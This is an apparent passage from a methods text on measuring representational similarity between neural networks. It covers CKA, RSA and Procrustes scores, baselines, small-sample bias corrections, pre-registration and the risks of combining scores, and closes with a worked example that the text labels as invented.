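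*Getting aligned on representational alignment* (Sucholutsky, Muttenthaler et al., 2025) gives an example of what one measure leaves out. One system devotes 99% of its neurons to signal A and 1% to signal B, and another does the reverse. Regression scores them as identical because each contains both signals, while RSA scores them as very different because most of their activity serves different purposes. If the signals are uncorrelated and equally strong in each neuron, linear CKA is 0.02 and the aligned cosine from Procrustes is 0.20.

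Sucholutsky and colleagues think researchers should use several measures where they can and check whether a conclusion holds across them, because different measures support different inferences. They don't say which measure's answer is right.

### The case for a single index

Some tasks, such as ranking models or training a network to resemble another system, need a single number. If one model scores higher on CKA and another on Procrustes, ranking them requires deciding how much each score counts. Training by gradient descent requires a quantity that changes smoothly with the activations, which CKA does and RSA with rank correlation does not.

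A shared index also makes results somewhat easier to compare across papers, but its implementations can differ. Cloos, Yang and Cueva (2024), in *A Framework for Standardizing Similarity Measures in a Rapidly Evolving Field*, found 12 versions of CKA in five code repositories. They tested the versions by comparing an artificial dataset of 40 inputs and 20 units with a copy to which they added increasing amounts of noise. Different versions gave widely different scores for the same pair of datasets, and no simple rescaling converted one version's scores into another's. A paper that reports "CKA" therefore has to specify the kernel, the estimator and any final step, such as taking the arccosine.

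Selective reporting is a more serious worry. The same software library contains about 100 measures from 14 packages, and a researcher can try many of them and publish only those that support a hypothesis. If 12 measures gave independent results and each had a 5% chance of showing a difference that does not exist, the chance that at least one would do so is $1-0.95^{12}$, or 46%. Real measures are correlated, so the true figure is lower, but readers who see only the chosen score cannot know how many others the researcher tried. Publishing three scores instead of one doesn't help if the researcher picked them after seeing the results.

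These are good reasons to name one main measure in advance, but the others should still be reported. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026), a study of language models, uses a bias-corrected CKA as its main measure and nearest-neighbour overlap as a check. A second measure matters most when researchers have trained a network to raise the first, since optimisation can give even random numbers a high CKA.

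### Fixing the comparison in advance

A workable procedure has five steps.

1. State the question precisely enough to say what would count as a difference. "Do both networks contain the same information?" and "Do single units play the same role?" are different questions.
2. Choose the inputs, the layers and the rule for leaving inputs out.
3. Choose a measure for each part of the question, so that the measures differ in what they ignore.
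4. Write down the exact version of each measure, the baselines, and the results that would count against the hypothesis, before computing any scores.
5. Report every score, including those that disagree, and label any analysis added later.

For step 3, the survey by Klabunde and colleagues tabulates the invariances of more than thirty measures. Two measures with the same invariances can still be worth reporting together if they weight weak components differently, as CKA and Procrustes do.

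Step 2 may matter more than step 3. Khaous and Wisniewski tested how well speech models reproduced the acoustic layout of vowels. When they merged 28 English vowel categories into 12, every score rose, but the six weakest representations gained 0.12 on average and the six strongest only 0.03, so the coarser categories narrowed the gap between weak and strong representations. No summary of a set of categories predicted its effect on the scores well, so they advise authors to list each category.

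They also advise comparing networks at matching depths. Picking each network's best layer accounted for 46% of the reported margin over simple acoustic features, which have only one layer to choose from.

Khaous and Wisniewski registered some predictions before running their study. One was that a rule excluding short vowels would distort the comparison most in languages where it most changed the mix of vowels. Across fifteen languages, the correlation between the two was only 0.12, which is not significant. Because the prediction was registered, they could not quietly drop it. The result means that researchers have to vary such a rule and recompute the scores, because the change in the vowel mix does not predict how much the rule distorts the comparison. Registration did not prevent errors in their code, and they published a list of those too.

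### When two measures are one piece of evidence

If two measures are mathematically equivalent, their agreement adds no evidence. Williams proved that linear CKA and the centred form of RSA are equivalent. Other pairs are nearly equivalent in practice. In *Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization* (2025), switching RSA from ordinary to rank correlation gave brain maps that correlated at 0.99 with the originals. Switching to CKA gave a correlation of 0.91, with higher scores in one object-related region and lower scores in early visual areas, so CKA added a little information.

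Potter and colleagues used several versions of CKA to test whether similar language models write less distinctive stories. In one analysis, three versions computed on Wikipedia text gave regression coefficients of −0.49, −0.50 and −0.51. On a second collection of texts, four versions gave values between −0.16 and −0.18. None of these coefficients differed significantly from zero. The agreement within each collection is good evidence that the kernel made little difference, but it doesn't count as three or four separate confirmations of the effect.

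To detect redundancy, a researcher can compute every measure on many pairs of models and correlate the results. The participation ratio of the correlation matrix's eigenvalues, used earlier to count effective dimensions, then gives an effective number of measures. This number is $m$ if all $m$ measures are uncorrelated and 1 if they are all perfectly correlated. The table gives it for the rank correlations that Khaous and Wisniewski report. They compare each representation with the acoustic layout rather than comparing pairs of models, but the calculation is the same.

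| Representations included | RSA and CKA | RSA and Procrustes | CKA and Procrustes | Effective number of measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 27 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 1.06 |
| 16, without untrained networks and an image model | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.78 | 1.22 |
| The same 16, English only | 0.86 | 0.64 | 0.79 | 1.38 |

If the set includes untrained networks, three measures provide barely more information than one, because all three easily separate trained from untrained networks. Researchers should therefore compute the correlations between measures on the kind of networks they are studying.

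A low correlation is harder to interpret, since an unreliable measure correlates only weakly with other measures. If two measures would correlate perfectly without noise, but each correlates at only 0.5 with itself across two halves of the inputs, we should expect a correlation of 0.5 between them. Ahlert, Klein and colleagues (2024) compared 69 ways of scoring vision models against primate brains and behaviour in *How Aligned are Different Alignment Metrics?* Across 80 models, the average correlation between pairs of scores was 0.198. They conclude that likeness to human perception has many dimensions, but this assumes that all 69 scores are sound.

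Sucholutsky and colleagues point out that most similarity measures give more weight to large differences in activation than to small ones, so even distinct measures can all miss the same faint signal.

### Baselines

A score needs something to compare it with, and each baseline rules out a different explanation.

The lowest bar is the score that the same pair of networks gets with shuffled inputs. If $b$ of $K$ shuffles score at least as high as the real pair, the p-value is

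$$p=\frac{b+1}{K+1}$$

With 200 shuffles, the smallest p-value a permutation test can give is 1/201, or about 0.005. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* recommends reporting this p-value next to a calibrated score, and correcting for multiple comparisons when there are many pairs of models. If the inputs come in groups, such as frames from the same video, the shuffling has to preserve the groups. Passing this test shows only that two networks have something in common, which may be no more than the images they both received.

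Untrained networks set a more demanding baseline. In the vowel study, trained speech and audio models had a median RSA score of 0.90. That score looks much less impressive beside the median of 0.50 for untrained networks of the same designs and the 0.85 for simple spectral features, which involve no learning. Rescaling the scores so that untrained networks are at 0% and a perfect match is at 100% puts the trained models at 80% and the spectral features at 71%. Rescaling also makes measures easier to compare. The gap between trained models and spectral features was 9.4% of the range for RSA, 8.7% for CKA and 6.7% for Procrustes.

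Training several copies of each network from different seeds shows how much their representations differ by chance. For most questions about two designs, this is the right baseline. A Procrustes cosine of 0.8 between the designs is a close match if copies of the same network also score 0.8, but a poor one if the copies score 0.95.

### Bias and uncertainty

The small-sample bias of ordinary CKA can reverse a comparison between layers of different widths. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* gives an approximation for independent random data with $n$ inputs and layers of $d_1$ and $d_2$ units:

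$$\mathrm{CKA}\approx\frac{d_1d_2}{\sqrt{\big(d_1^2+(n+1)d_1\big)\big(d_2^2+(n+1)d_2\big)}}$$

For 1,000 inputs, a layer of 500 random units has a similarity score of 0.33 with another layer of 500 random units and 0.52 with a layer of 4,000. The wider layer looks like the better match, though all three layers contain only noise.

Most of this bias comes from the diagonal of the Gram matrix, which holds each input's similarity to itself. Those entries are positive in any network, so two unrelated Gram matrices always have them in common. The usual correction leaves the diagonal out:

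$$H(K,L)=\frac{1}{n(n-3)}\left[\sum_{i\neq j}K_{ij}L_{ij}+\frac{\sum_i k_i\,\sum_i l_i}{(n-1)(n-2)}-\frac{2}{n-2}\sum_i k_il_i\right]$$

Here $k_i$ and $l_i$ are the row sums of $K$ and $L$, excluding the diagonal. The first term compares similarities between different inputs, and the other two apply the centring. Corrected CKA is $H(K,L)/\sqrt{H(K,K)\,H(L,L)}$. It can be negative and is close to zero for unrelated data.

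The correction changed the conclusion for real brain recordings. When magnetic recordings from people looking at pictures were compared with two image classifiers, ordinary CKA was as high for shuffled pictures as for correctly matched ones. Corrected CKA was near zero in both cases. With brain scans, corrected CKA was small but positive for the matched pictures only.

Scores computed from recordings of only some of a region's neurons need a further correction. *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* explains that the score's numerator compares two separate groups of neurons, while each term in its denominator compares a group with itself. Chance variation in which neurons were sampled therefore inflates only the denominator, which makes the score too low. Researchers can avoid this problem in artificial networks by recording every unit.

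Each score also needs an interval that reflects the choice of inputs. The standard bootstrap draws $n$ inputs with replacement, which brings back almost as many self-similarities as the correction removed. On average, a resample contains $n-1$ off-diagonal entries that compare an input with its own duplicate. A simple alternative is to score many random halves of the inputs, drawn without replacement. For a score that behaves roughly like an average, the spread across halves approximates the standard error for the full set. With several copies of each network, the resampling must also cover whole networks, because pairs that include the same network are not independent.

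### When to combine scores

Combining the scores into one index makes sense when someone has to choose between representations or rank them, provided they fix the weights beforehand and also report the separate scores. A plain average is risky because the score that varies most dominates it. If two uncorrelated scores have standard deviations of 0.10 and 0.03, the first accounts for 92% of the variance in their average.

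An average can hide large differences between the measures it combines. Brain-Score, a public leaderboard, averages how well vision models match primate brain recordings and behaviour. Ahlert and colleagues found that the behavioural scores alone explained 95% of the variance in the overall score, while the neural scores alone explained 33%. The two models with the highest overall scores ranked only 71st and 75th on the neural scores.

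Rescaling every score to the same mean and standard deviation produced a ranking that correlated at 0.92 with the original ranking, while averaging each model's ranks produced one that correlated at 0.47. Neither method is clearly right, because rescaled scores change whenever someone adds a model, and ranks discard the size of the differences.

When the question is how two networks differ, reporting the scores separately is better than averaging them. A pair with a CKA of 0.98 and a Procrustes cosine of 0.70 has the same average as a pair with 0.84 on both, although the gap between the first pair's scores suggests a specific kind of difference. Graph fusion also loses this information, and Wu and colleagues say that individual measures are still necessary to interpret a fused score. Activation sparsity shouldn't be included in an average because it describes one network at a time.

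### An illustrative report

This example is invented. P and Q are two image classifier designs, both 92% accurate. A researcher trains five copies of each and records the activations of 512 units in the last hidden layer for 10,000 new images. Each similarity score is an average over the 25 pairs of one P network and one Q network. The seed baseline is the range of scores over the 20 pairs of networks with the same design.

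| Question | Measure | Score | Seed baseline | Permitted conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do the strongest patterns match? | Corrected linear CKA | 0.98 | 0.97 to 0.99 | P and Q match as closely as two copies of one design |
| Do they still match when weaker patterns count for more? | Procrustes, aligned cosine | 0.70 | 0.90 to 0.93 | P and Q differ by more than the seed explains |
| Do single units match? | Soft matching, correlation | 0.31 | 0.52 to 0.58 | Their units differ by more than the seed explains |
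| How unevenly is activity spread over units for each image? | Gini index | P 0.81, Q 0.46 | Copies differ by at most 0.03 | P concentrates its activity in fewer units |

With shuffled images, CKA is below 0.01 and the aligned cosine is below 0.1, so chance does not explain the first two scores. The last column does not measure how P and Q work or what they output. In the conference tutorial *Adaptive, degenerate, and yet comparable?*, Grant, Braun and colleagues (2026) warn that neural network theory challenges the general assumption that similar representations mean similar computation.

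The researcher should first check for outliers, since a few extreme images could produce the high CKA. Suppose it stays at 0.98 without the 1% of images that have the largest activations. CKA and Procrustes then fit together easily. If ten strong components with 7% of the variance each match exactly, and the other 30% is spread evenly over 100 weak components with no overlap, the aligned cosine is 10 × 0.07 = 0.70. CKA is

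$$\frac{10\times0.07^2}{10\times0.07^2+100\times0.003^2}=\frac{0.0490}{0.0499}\approx0.98$$

The same two scores could also arise if both networks contained all the weak patterns, but some were very faint in P and others were very faint in Q. Linear regression can separate the two cases because it can amplify a faint pattern. P's activations would explain about 70% of the variance in Q's in the first case and nearly all of it in the second. The researcher chose this test after seeing the scores, so the report has to label it as a follow-up.

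The difference in sparsity is a separate finding. A rotation can change sparsity without affecting CKA or Procrustes, so the gap in the Gini index cannot explain the low cosine. The gap may partly explain the low soft matching score, because a unit that responds to few images is a poor match for one that responds to many.

If the regression explains 71%, Q has patterns that a linear readout of P cannot recover. The next step is to find out whether Q uses them.

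1. On half of the images, fit a linear regression that predicts Q's activations from P's.
2. On the other half, replace Q's activations with the predicted ones and let Q's output layer classify the images.
3. Do the same with predictions from another copy of Q.
4. Compare how many of Q's answers change in each case.

If the predictions from P change about as many answers as those from the other copy of Q, the patterns that P lacks matter little for this task. They may be leftover detail from the images. If the predictions from P change many more answers, Q depends on those patterns for the images whose answers changed.

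P could still reach the same answers in a different way, so the researcher also needs to test whether P and Q make the same mistakes more or less often than two copies of Q do. The test should include blurred or otherwise altered images, because networks that agree on ordinary inputs can differ on unusual ones. *Measuring Error Alignment for Decision-Making Systems* (2024) reports that closely matching behaviour is strong evidence of similar representations in machine systems. For P and Q, the researcher would have to infer behaviour from representations instead, so the errors need to be measured separately.

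To test what a difference in sparsity means, the researcher can instead switch off one unit at a time and count how many classes lose accuracy. If P's concentrated activity means that its units are more specialised, switching one off should reduce accuracy on fewer classes in P than in Q. If the number of affected classes is the same in both, we can infer little from the difference in the Gini index about what single units do for this task.
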